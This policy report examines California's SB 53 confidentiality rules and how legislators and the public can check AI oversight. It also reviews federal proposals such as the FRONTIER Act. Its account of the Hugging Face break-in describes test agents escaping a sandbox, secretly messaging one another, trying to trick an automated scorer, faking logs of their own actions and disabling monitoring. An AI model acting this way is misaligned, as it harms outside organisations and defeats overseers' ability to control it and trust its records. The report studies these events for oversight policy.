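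Developers have given CAISI unreleased models and versions with weakened safeguards, even though no law specifically protects AI companies' submissions. So developers will evidently share very valuable material without a blanket exemption like California's.

However, Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act already protected much of what developers shared, and the unpublished agreements probably add confidentiality terms of their own. Developers also got help finding flaws in return, and some may have wanted to stay on good terms with an administration that has shown it can restrict a model. The testing agreements are evidence against the need for a new statute, but they are weak evidence of what companies would do if the public could see their submissions.

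Developers also voluntarily publish a surprising amount about their internal models. Charnock and colleagues collect several examples. Before releasing its Mythos model, Anthropic published detailed benchmark results and disclosed a large jump in the model's ability to carry out cyber operations. It also said that staff using a preview reported becoming about four times as productive on average, and that it had set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before using it widely in-house. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment, and how employees can raise concerns.

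Most of these disclosures are also good publicity. A jump in capability impresses customers, and describing monitoring is much less awkward than publishing how often it misses things. OpenAI's detailed account of the Hugging Face break-in is harder to explain as advertising, though Hugging Face already knew about the attack and others were asking questions. These examples weaken the claim that companies will reveal nothing embarrassing unless officials promise to keep it secret, but they don't show that a company would volunteer entry (c) if nobody else had noticed the problem.

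Public disclosure can make companies behave better. Bommasani and colleagues argue that when companies publish their safety measures and someone verifies them, those that fall behind attract scrutiny, so companies compete to improve. Charnock and colleagues similarly expect developers to want a reputation for being best in class. Secret filings remove this pressure, though they may make companies more candid.

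### How far the evidence goes

Nobody has compared what similar AI companies report with and without a promise of secrecy. SB 53's exemption has covered every internal-use risk summary since the law took effect, so there is no earlier period to compare. New York and Illinois have copied the exemption, which removes the most natural comparison between states. Outsiders also can't judge how frank the summaries are, because the exemption keeps them from reading any.

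Other industries provide hints of varying strength. Secrecy seems likely to help when people report voluntarily and have something specific to lose, as pilots did, and it probably helps most when the recipient can't punish them. There is little sign that secrecy alone sustains reporting, given what happened to the cyber-threat exchange. When the law requires a report, as with car crashes, companies mostly file one whether or not it will be kept secret, but it is harder to make them include the worst details.

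In the sample summary, publishing the training method would do real damage even if the company kept reporting just as frankly, so the case for hiding it doesn't depend much on candour. The case for hiding the miss rate rests almost entirely on the claim that secrecy keeps companies candid, and the evidence for that claim is thin. A cautious official might still want to keep the miss rate confidential for the first year or two, since a company that has learned to write vaguely may find it hard to stop. That concern supports a trial period, but SB 53's exemption has no end date.

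Europe may eventually offer a better test. Some companies send full Model Reports to the EU's AI Office, where the public can at least try to obtain them, and summaries to California, where the exemption prevents public access. An official with access to both could check whether companies are franker with the AI Office about the same model. If they are, fear of disclosure can't be the main reason companies hold back in California. The AI Office's power to demand more documents and impose much larger fines could also explain the difference.

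## Can the public and legislators tell whether oversight works?

In California, the public and legislators mostly can't tell whether oversight works. By December 2026 the public could see that SB 53 had required no report when hundreds of AI agents broke into another company, and a watchdog group had found that a developer appeared to have broken its own published rules. But outsiders couldn't tell whether developers file everything they should, whether the filings are accurate or what Cal OES does with them. Legislators can ask for private briefings, but when a committee chair asked at a public hearing in August whether any filings had arrived, the chair didn't get a number.

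### What a legislator would need to know

To judge whether SB 53 works, a legislator would need answers to five questions:

| Question | Where an answer could come from in December 2026 | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Do companies report every event they should? | Nowhere, except for a company the Attorney General has investigated | Events that companies didn't notice or didn't file |
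| Are the reports accurate? | Nowhere, because the filing alone can't show it | The test data and logs behind the report |
| Does Cal OES read the reports and act on them? | A confidential briefing | An outside check on what Cal OES says about itself |
| Is the reporting threshold right? | Public sources | Near misses that no company has published |
| Do companies change their conduct? | Public sources, in part | Independent evidence that the changes work |

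A briefing would help most with understanding what Cal OES does, and much less with unreported events, because the agency doesn't know about those either.

CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026) transcribes a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity that two Assembly committees held on 10 August. Assemblymember Jeff Gonzalez complained that lawmakers hear about incidents only afterwards. Jacqui Irwin, who chairs the cybersecurity committee, advised colleagues to invite Cal OES to brief them in their offices. A briefing could cover incident reports, but SB 53 doesn't clearly let the agency volunteer the internal-use risk summaries.

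### How the Hugging Face break-in became known

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an automated intruder had got into its systems. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack itself. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own AI was responsible.

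OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them switched off. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected it to the outside and worked their way through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington can say how often similar things have happened at companies that kept quiet. In this case a victim noticed, but if the models had stopped inside OpenAI's own network, the public would have depended on OpenAI to disclose the incident.

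The publicity had at least one good effect. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber-threat policy at Anthropic, told the August hearing that the company had searched about 141,000 of its own test logs because of OpenAI's disclosure and found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. A confidential report to Cal OES probably wouldn't have prompted that search, because SB 53's list of who may receive incident reports doesn't include other developers.

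### What METR could find out

OpenAI let two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigate at its offices for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

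The investigation also changed the explanation of why the attack happened. OpenAI said early on that the models thought Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. A fix that only guards the answers more carefully wouldn't stop an agent that is trying to tamper with the scoring.

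OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine. Earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned fixes were out of scope. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, whereas the investigators' private report to the company had used more than 100. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

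*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* gives legislators a detailed account of what the agents did but almost nothing about whether OpenAI now controls them better. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to examine whether training caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would address the causes. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them fuller records after they pointed out gaps, so it was a little harsh of a reader commenting on an online copy of the report to blame the company for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

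### Why SB 53 didn't require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. He probably meant the incident rather than the company, because OpenAI has published the safety framework that the law requires of large developers. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes the state's position the same way.

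SB 53 mostly defines critical safety incidents by the harm they cause, and there were no reported deaths or injuries. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but this doesn't count in a test designed to provoke it. KQED interpreted the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running.

METR's findings make that less obvious. The agents researched how to fake, edit or delete the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained successful fakes. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke this kind of deception. But the fakes were small and mainly aimed at fooling an automatic scorer. The law also requires the deception to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it is debatable whether it did. The state may well have been right, but Snow gave its view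 16 days before METR's report appeared. Cal OES doesn't seem to have explained publicly how it weighed the deception.

The threshold may also leave out models that should be covered. Guru told lawmakers that one of the models in Anthropic's incidents wasn't a frontier model, and suggested they consider whether the law should cover less capable models. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving such models but doesn't require it, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack.

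Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. By September, according to Pho, he was saying that Governor Newsom had made a mistake by vetoing SB 1047 and signing a narrower law. A legislator could conclude from public sources alone that SB 53 is too narrow, but a list of the incidents that companies haven't published would make it easier to choose a better threshold.

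### What the subpoena and lawsuit revealed

California Attorney General Rob Bonta didn't need an incident report to act. He announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance.

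OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to the complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If those figures are right, the public had been told of at most a third of the incidents, and no journalist could have obtained the larger number.

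This is an allegation in a lawsuit, and some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to technical and independent reports the company had published. OpenAI has published a good deal that SB 53 probably didn't require, but someone who read everything the company published would apparently still not know about most of the incidents.

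Governments can also learn of incidents late. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". SB 53 wouldn't have prevented the delay, because its incident reports go to Cal OES, not to foreign governments.

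### Have companies changed their conduct?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they have changed how they run tests. OpenAI announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and extra monitoring. Its representative at the August hearing, John Lindsay, said the company had completely redesigned its testing environment. Guru said Anthropic had stopped running tests with open internet access until it could monitor them properly.

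Outsiders can't easily tell whether these changes worked. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This could mean that the new safeguards were weak, or that the company had got better at noticing and admitting problems. METR's investigation can't show which explanation is right because it did not cover OpenAI's fixes.

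### Secrecy or a narrow definition?

SB 53's records exemption had almost nothing to do with how little the public knew about the Hugging Face case. The state read the law as not requiring OpenAI to file an incident report, so Cal OES had no required report to withhold. The same is probably true of most of the 80 incidents, so repealing the exemption wouldn't have revealed them. A broader definition of a critical safety incident would at least have brought them to officials' attention.

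The exemption matters much more for the internal-use risk summaries. Snow testified that OpenAI had detected similar misbehaviour by its agents in the weeks before the attack but hadn't fixed the problem in time. Bonta now calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The public can't find out whether OpenAI's summaries from the first half of 2026 mentioned the risk that agents would break out of a test, and Cal OES probably can't volunteer the answer to a legislator. If the summaries did mention it, Cal OES had a warning, and legislators should ask what it did with it. If they didn't, they weren't much use as an early warning.

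### How many filings has Cal OES received?

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, which analysed SB 53 before it passed. She told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, then asked Snow whether any reports had reached the state's portal.

Snow gave no number in his reply, saying only that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents before he moved on to the threshold. In his opening statement he had said that Cal OES "can receive" quarterly summaries from large developers, which doesn't show whether it has received any. Cal OES doesn't seem to have published a count by early December either.

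The records exemption doesn't cover totals, so it doesn't explain the missing number. Perhaps Snow didn't have the figure with him. But a total of zero would be embarrassing, and would suggest that companies were ignoring the law or that it applied to hardly anyone. Bauer-Kahan didn't press him. She said companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than what the state would get under SB 53.

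Legislators did learn that, after the summer's incidents, the office's cybersecurity centre briefed developers on their duties under SB 53 and was drawing up procedures for responding to extreme incidents. The law had been in force for seven months by then, so if a developer had reported a serious incident in the spring, the office apparently wouldn't have finished working out how to handle it.

### What a yearly total can show

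Cal OES's anonymised annual reports, due from January 2027, may tell legislators very little if only a few companies file. Suppose five companies report to Cal OES, with these invented figures:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 20 | 10 |
| Share that companies reported | 10% | 60% |
| Total in the annual report | 2 | 6 |

Incidents have halved, and companies have become much more honest about them. A legislator who sees only the bottom row would think that incidents had tripled, and might conclude that the law is failing just as it starts to work.

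The report may also fail to keep companies anonymous. Suppose the next year's report describes one incident, in which a model deceived the engineers monitoring it. If reporters call all five companies and four deny that it was theirs, everyone can guess the fifth. Even if nobody comments, each of the four uninvolved companies knows that the incident happened at one of the others, and has good reason to believe any rumour it has heard about which one. Cal OES could prevent this by leaving out what happened and when, but then the report would contain little beyond the number of incidents.

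The first real report could be even less informative. If Cal OES keeps to its view of the Hugging Face attack, and no company had a worse incident, the office could truthfully tell the Legislature that there were no critical safety incidents in 2026.

### Checking a company against its own promises

Public documents allow a much more precise check. In May OpenAI published the safety framework that SB 53 requires. It said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each kind, it would place the model in one of three tiers, which determine the safeguards the model needs.

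In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, compared this framework with OpenAI's releases. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI hadn't assigned tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and the Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times.

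OpenAI replied that it is confident it complies. It had assessed the models under a different internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and said the May document explains how its existing practices fit the legal requirements. But the July incident was a loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI might have assigned tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires a large developer's transparency report to summarise the risk assessments made under its framework, so the complaint looks fairly strong.

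Outsiders could make this comparison without a leak or a subpoena, but they can't make it for models that OpenAI uses only in-house, because the assessments of those models go to Cal OES confidentially.

The comparison also can't show whether the promise was good. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, argues that a company could in effect announce that it does nothing about these risks, or drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version of its policy.

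The group's more basic objection is that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group considers SB 53 a good first step but a woefully inadequate model for federal law.

Events in 2026 largely support this criticism. The public learned about the break-in from the victim, about the missing risk tiers from a nonprofit and about the 80 incidents from a lawsuit. As far as outsiders can tell, none of this began with a filing to Cal OES. These informal channels arguably worked quickly, since Bonta sued four months after the attack, but they relied on a well-known company detecting the attack and speaking up. A problem like the 14% miss rate for internal monitoring in the sample summary has no victim to report it.

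### Checking an agency that found nothing

Public records can expose weak oversight even when the agency has noticed no problem. A 2023 California law requires the state's Department of Technology to publish an annual inventory of "high-risk" automated systems, which help make important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job or health care. In 2025 the department reported that state agencies used none.

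Two researchers wrote in CalMatters' *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use* that when they asked for the data behind this finding, they received a single spreadsheet with "no" beside every agency and nothing to suggest that the department had enquired further. The department had apparently accepted the agencies' answers without checking them, though this doesn't prove that the finding was wrong.

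Other public information suggested the finding was wrong. Journalists pointed out that the state prison system had already reported using software to predict how people would behave after release. The employment department had used a fraud-detection system that paused benefits for 600,000 people in late 2020.

The 2026 inventory listed six high-risk systems in use, according to LAist's *California admits using high-risk AI*. One of them, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, had been in use for at least a decade. The department said it found more systems because it examined agencies' answers more thoroughly and met with some agencies to ask questions.

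It isn't clear how much the records request contributed to this, since journalists had criticised the first inventory too. The two researchers conclude that transparency laws of this kind are bound to fail, because agencies still report on themselves, nobody has to verify their answers and there is no penalty for wrong ones. They also name two systems that they think the new inventory should have included. Still, the second inventory was better than the first, and outsiders could show how little checking had gone into the first because the spreadsheet was a public record.

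A similar request to Cal OES could yield the office's own logs and letters, but not the companies' reports. A journalist might therefore learn that the office had asked no questions about a risk summary, but not be able to tell whether it should have asked any. The Department of Technology also has to advise the Legislature on SB 53's definitions, and legislators would be wise to ask for the evidence behind that advice.

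### Can officials check what the public can't?

Supporters of confidential filing can reply that officials and judges can do the checking for the public. The Attorney General can subpoena a company's records, judges can read sealed documents, and officials with security clearances can examine models in classified settings. Lindsay told the August hearing that OpenAI was already sharing lessons from the break-in with CAISI and its British counterpart.

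Bonta's lawsuit is good evidence for this view. His office obtained information that OpenAI hadn't published, then told the public what it most needed to know, which was how many incidents the company had left out. It could do that without describing each one to attackers.

But Bonta began with an attack that had been in the news for weeks. SB 53 sends the internal-use summaries to Cal OES, not to him, so he might not have known to look if Hugging Face had missed the intrusion. Officials without a subpoena or a filing can be as poorly informed as anyone else. For example, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which announced that 15 states were demanding answers, describes the experimental model as "released", though OpenAI had been testing it internally.

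Relying on officials also means trusting that they do the work. CAISI tests OpenAI's models, but the public doesn't know whether CAISI's testers had warned the company that agents might break out, or had even looked for this. A congressional committee could ask CAISI, though other members of Congress have a weaker claim to an answer. They would also struggle to judge whether federal officials had followed their own rules, because the White House hasn't published its review framework.

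A court case is slow and covers one company's past conduct. If the California suit goes to trial, OpenAI may have to produce its incident records, and some could become public, but if the company settles first, the records may never be released. A legislator who wants to know what happened in the more than 50 unpublished incidents would then have to ask Bonta's office for a briefing or persuade a committee to issue its own subpoena.

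## Can oversight be checked without giving secrets away?

Outsiders can mostly check oversight without learning secrets. To judge how officials handled the sample summary, an outsider needs the 14% miss rate and a record of what the office did about it, but not the training method or the exposed password. It is harder to decide who should separate what outsiders need from what should stay secret, because the company and the agency may each have something to hide.

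### Sorting a filing

The most detailed attempt to sort this information comes from Charnock and colleagues. Their advice divides it between a public report and a private one, roughly as follows:

| Subject | Suitable for the public | For regulators or trusted third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores; broad differences between internal and public models | Computing figures that the company can't safely summarise |
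| Use | General kinds of task, such as coding or generating training data | Which training pipelines the models work in, and how autonomously |
| Safeguards | A general account of monitoring and of training for good behaviour | Details of particular monitors and filters |
| Governance | How staff raise concerns and how the company responds to incidents | Which employees can use the models; details of audits |

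A company could write the public version with fairly little extra work by redacting the quarterly summary it already prepares for California. Some details could also become public later. For example, a developer could tell regulators immediately which family of models an internal model belongs to, and tell the public after a short delay.

Charnock and colleagues pick out four disclosures that they think would be useful and cost companies little:

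- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and what it plans to do if it sees them
- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones
- what safeguards apply to internal models
- what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how.

In the sample summary, the public version could mention that the company uses one model to write training problems for another. Only officials would see the rest of entry (a) and all of entry (b). Entry (c) is harder to classify. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose how they have stress-tested their safeguards, but they expect companies to resist if the results look bad. A sensible compromise would be to publish the overall miss rate and keep the breakdown by type of attack private, because a thief could use the breakdown to choose an attack.

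However, Charnock and colleagues leave the final choice to developers until the risks of disclosure are clearer. A company embarrassed by the 14% figure could therefore include it only in the private version. The researchers also concede that outsiders can't easily verify either version without access to the models and the systems around them.

### Publishing findings but not inputs

An agency can keep a company's documents private and publish its own conclusions, as the UK's AI Security Institute often does. For the sample summary, the agency might report that the company's monitoring missed 14% of test attacks in March and that the company had agreed to a new test by June. Readers would learn entry (c) and what officials did about it, but not the other two entries.

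The main cost is expert staff. Cal OES receives only the company's summary, so a finding based on it would repeat the company's figure with the state's authority behind it. To add anything, officials would have to run their own attacks or at least read the test logs.

This design can fail if the agency publishes selectively. An agency that hopes to test the company's next model has a reason to leave out its worst findings. It could make omissions visible by committing in advance to publish a notice on a fixed date about every model it examines, even if it can only report that testing isn't finished.

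### Making companies justify each secret

SB 53 requires companies to explain redactions in the documents they publish, but nobody routinely checks the explanations. American chemicals law shows what checking them would involve.

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, companies give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) information about industrial chemicals. For decades the agency seldom challenged their confidentiality claims, which had no end date. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 95% of notices for new chemicals contained information the company claimed was confidential.

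Congress rewrote the rules in 2016:

- Companies must normally justify a claim when they file the information, not years later when somebody asks for it.
- The EPA must review most claims that hide a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of other claims, generally within 90 days.
- Most claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again.

Companies can claim confidentiality for some ordinary business secrets, including manufacturing processes and customers' names, without justifying the claims in advance, and those claims don't expire. Since 1976, the act has given little confidentiality protection to health and safety studies of chemicals on the market.

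The sample summary fits this scheme well. The training method resembles a manufacturing process, so it would easily stay secret. The miss rate resembles a safety study, so the company couldn't hide it. Secrecy for the exposed password needs to expire sooner than ten years, perhaps 90 days after engineers fix the fault.

#### What the 2016 reform achieved

The results so far are moderately encouraging. When the EPA updated its list of chemicals in 2019, just under 20% of the chemicals in active use (about 7,800 of roughly 40,700) had confidential identities. This figure isn't comparable with the 95% from 2005, which counted notices containing any confidential information.

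But a duty to review claims doesn't guarantee that officials ask good questions. The EPA had dropped its questions about whether a competitor could identify a chemical by analysing the product, although an identity that anyone can discover this way isn't really secret. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that dropping these questions was arbitrary. An AI regulator would similarly need to ask whether rivals already know a training method.

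The expiry rule has hardly been tested, because the first ten-year claims came due only in June 2026.

Reviewing only a sample of claims can also miss a company that makes few unjustified ones. If officials check 25% of claims at random, a company that makes eight unjustified claims has about a 10% chance that none of them is checked (0.75^8). A company that makes just one, perhaps to hide a miss rate, has a 75% chance. But there are so few frontier developers that officials could review every claim. Six companies that each filed four summaries a year, with ten redactions in each, would produce 240 claims a year, or about one per working day.

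#### Who settles a dispute?

An analysis in Lawfare calls for an explicit procedure for the government to verify or contest redactions, and argues that states have the authority to create one. It also notes that, subject to some further conditions, the legal definition of a trade secret covers virtually any information a firm has actually kept secret. A company could therefore try to claim the 14% figure as a trade secret. To prevent that, the rules would have to consider what a competitor could do with the information as well as whether the company had kept it private.

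### A public-interest override

An override permits or requires officials to release information that otherwise qualifies for secrecy. EU and UK law require officials to weigh the public interest for some kinds of information. The chemicals law has a narrower rule that requires the EPA to disclose confidential information when necessary to protect health or the environment from an unreasonable risk.

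In the sample summary, an override would matter most for entry (c). If the monitored model was good at hacking and the company refused to improve its monitoring, officials could publish the miss rate to warn customers and pressure the company. They could rarely justify publishing the training method, and publishing the password before the engineers had fixed the fault would increase the danger.

This design leaves companies uncertain, since they can't know in advance when officials will consider a danger serious enough to justify release. A narrow test and a chance to object beforehand help.

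The more serious weakness is that the agency usually decides whether to use the override. An official who ignored the 14% figure in March is unlikely to announce in June that the public urgently needed to know about it. Someone outside the agency, such as an attorney general or a court, should therefore be able to invoke it. At the federal level, this would probably require a new statute, because FOIA has no general exception for disclosures that serve the public interest.

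### Briefing a committee in private

Officials could show a legislative committee the whole sample summary, including the password, without releasing any of it to the public. This takes little time or money, and the legislators who see the summary can change the law.

The main AI safety bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give Congress a limited way to check oversight. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Within three days, four congressional committees would receive a copy of the order, the reasons for it and any technical assessment the department had prepared. But Congress would learn about ordinary incident reports only through an anonymised annual report, and the bill doesn't require officials to send Congress companies' internal-use summaries. The committees would therefore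 hear promptly when the Secretary suspended a model, but not when officials read a worrying summary and did nothing.

Private briefings can also silence the people who attend them. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a briefing on a secret surveillance programme. He then complained in a letter to Vice President Cheney that he couldn't properly evaluate the programme because he couldn't consult his staff or a lawyer. The public learned about the programme from a newspaper more than two years later.

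Much of that problem came from the rules for the briefing, and legislators can write better ones. Those rules could let them bring technical staff who accept the same duty of confidentiality. They could also let the committee publish its conclusions without the agency's permission, such as a finding that the company's monitoring had performed poorly and officials had taken three months to respond. Most business secrets deserve less protection than classified information, and the Senate already lets its intelligence committee vote to release classified information, although the President can object and send the question to the full Senate.

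A committee also depends on the agency to choose what to present. Requiring the agency to give the committee a complete list of filings, with the date of each and the agency's response, would make it harder to leave out an awkward case.

### Auditing the agency

An auditor can examine the officials without examining the company. An inspector general works inside a federal department but investigates it independently. GAO works for Congress, and California's State Auditor could examine Cal OES if a legislative committee asked.

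The auditor would count the summaries received and check how quickly officials read them and whether they followed up on bad results. The published report could mention that the office took 94 days to answer one company about poor monitoring, without naming the company or giving the 14% figure. None of the three entries has to become public. GAO must keep an agency's records as confidential as the agency must, so giving GAO access doesn't weaken the promise of confidentiality to the company.

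Such audits already work in a similar field. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general showed that companies were sharing information about far fewer cyber threats with the government, and the public didn't need to see that information to learn of the decline.

The *FRONTIER Act* would require a yearly GAO report on whether AI companies' auditors are independent and whether there are enough of them. It wouldn't require a similar report on how the Commerce Department handles what companies file. GAO could still investigate that if Congress asked, but a standing requirement would cost little and would cover years when no one in Congress asked.

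Agency audits are slow, and they check procedure more easily than judgement. An office might read every summary on time and still misunderstand it, so the auditor needs staff who know how AI monitoring works. Inspectors general are also vulnerable to political pressure. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. GAO is safer from such pressure because it belongs to Congress.

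This seems to be the best trade-off among the designs. It directly checks whether officials act on what they know, and it gives companies almost no new reason to withhold information.

### Independent auditors who publish a conclusion

Auditing the agency still leaves open whether the company's figures are right. Under the *FRONTIER Act*, the largest developers would have to hire "independent verification organizations" licensed by the Commerce Department. This would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. The process has several steps:

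1. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, staff and systems, and must disclose any important limit on that access.
2. At least every six months, the auditor sends a report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company can't soften it first.
3. The company has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems. The auditor then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the plan is good enough.
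4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and justify the redactions.
5. Federal officials, or state attorneys general who have joined the scheme, can ask the department to review a redaction that seems too broad. It must decide within 30 days and may read the full report in private.

The audit expressly covers models that a company uses in-house, so an auditor could repeat the test behind entry (c). The public would then get an outside verdict on the company's monitoring, but it might not get the miss rate, because the bill allows redactions that are reasonably necessary to protect a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". The company would argue that a monitoring system is such a mechanism. The better reading is that a miss rate alone doesn't reveal how the monitoring works, but the department could decide otherwise.

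A journalist couldn't start that dispute, since only officials can ask for a review. The department's Under Secretary for AI Security decides the dispute and also receives the filings. A separate reviewer would be better, because the Under Secretary might not want anyone to see a warning the office had ignored.

#### Will auditors go easy on their clients?

One objection is that a company can choose an auditor who won't cause trouble. There is good evidence that this happens, and that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked helps. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested an alternative in an experiment with several hundred plants. For some plants, auditors were chosen at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and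 knew that someone would recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

The *FRONTIER Act* adopts only part of that remedy. An auditor must show that it is independent to get a licence, and loses the licence if models it approved turn out not to be safe enough, unless it had warned about the problem and the company ignored the warning. The department can also order a further assessment to check an auditor's findings. But the developer still picks the auditor, and the bill protects auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Random assignment and a common fund would strengthen the bill considerably, though there may be too few qualified auditors for random assignment to work.

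### What the 2026 proposals would keep secret

Several proposals in 2026 would give officials more information, but they pay uneven attention to who else could read it.

| Proposal | What it would add | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's request to amend SB 53 (August) | Coverage of models still in training or evaluation | No new clause reported; SB 53's exemption would cover any added incident reports |
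| *FRONTIER Act* (July) | Federal filings and licensed auditors | FOIA exemption for auditors' material, but none for incident reports or internal-use summaries |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill (leaked in October) | Outside evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | No clause reported |
| Framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation (October) | Disclosure of how companies use AI to develop new models | No clause reported |

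OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the company's own models broke into Hugging Face without triggering the law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants developers to monitor unreleased models for potential serious incidents. It would define these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would help officials learn about similar attacks, but the public would still have no right to read the reports unless California also changed the exemption.

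#### The gaps in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* has sponsors from both parties and was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan. It improves on SB 53 in two relevant ways. A company that redacts a published safety framework or transparency report would have to send the full text to the Commerce Department. The bill would also count any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

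Under the bill, the sample summary would go to the department "confidentially", and only staff with a specific need to know could read it. But the bill's FOIA exemption covers only the auditors' reports and related material. A journalist who requested the summary would therefore face Exemption 4 and arguments over whether a miss rate is "commercial" and what harm its release would do. The promise of confidentiality would help the company's case, but entry (c) would still have a better chance of release than in California.

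Even the exemption for auditors' material may not work as intended, because the clause cites FOIA as a whole and newer secrecy laws must cite Exemption 3 specifically. The government could argue that Congress plainly meant to keep the material secret, but adding the citation before the bill passes would be easier.

State attorneys general who join the scheme would receive companies' incident reports and internal-use summaries, but the bill wouldn't exempt their copies from state records laws, which leaves another gap. A journalist could then request them from the participating state with the weakest exemptions. That is a poor way to decide what becomes public, though it may please supporters of openness, because it could expose the password as easily as the miss rate.

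The bill would also override state laws on AI companies' risk disclosures, audits and incident reports. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) reads the bill as displacing the laws in California, New York and Illinois. If that is right, AI companies would stop sending new summaries to Cal OES, and the federal rules would largely replace SB 53's exemption.

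#### Anthropic's draft and other ideas

Anthropic's draft would override the same kinds of state law. It would let evaluators certify themselves, and Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicting that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and their pay couldn't depend on the result. The pay rule wouldn't stop a company from paying the full fee for a harsh report and hiring a different evaluator the next year.

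Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's existing policy ideas into legal language and didn't include everything it wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If a final version had no confidentiality provision, Exemption 4 would govern whatever evaluators sent to the department.

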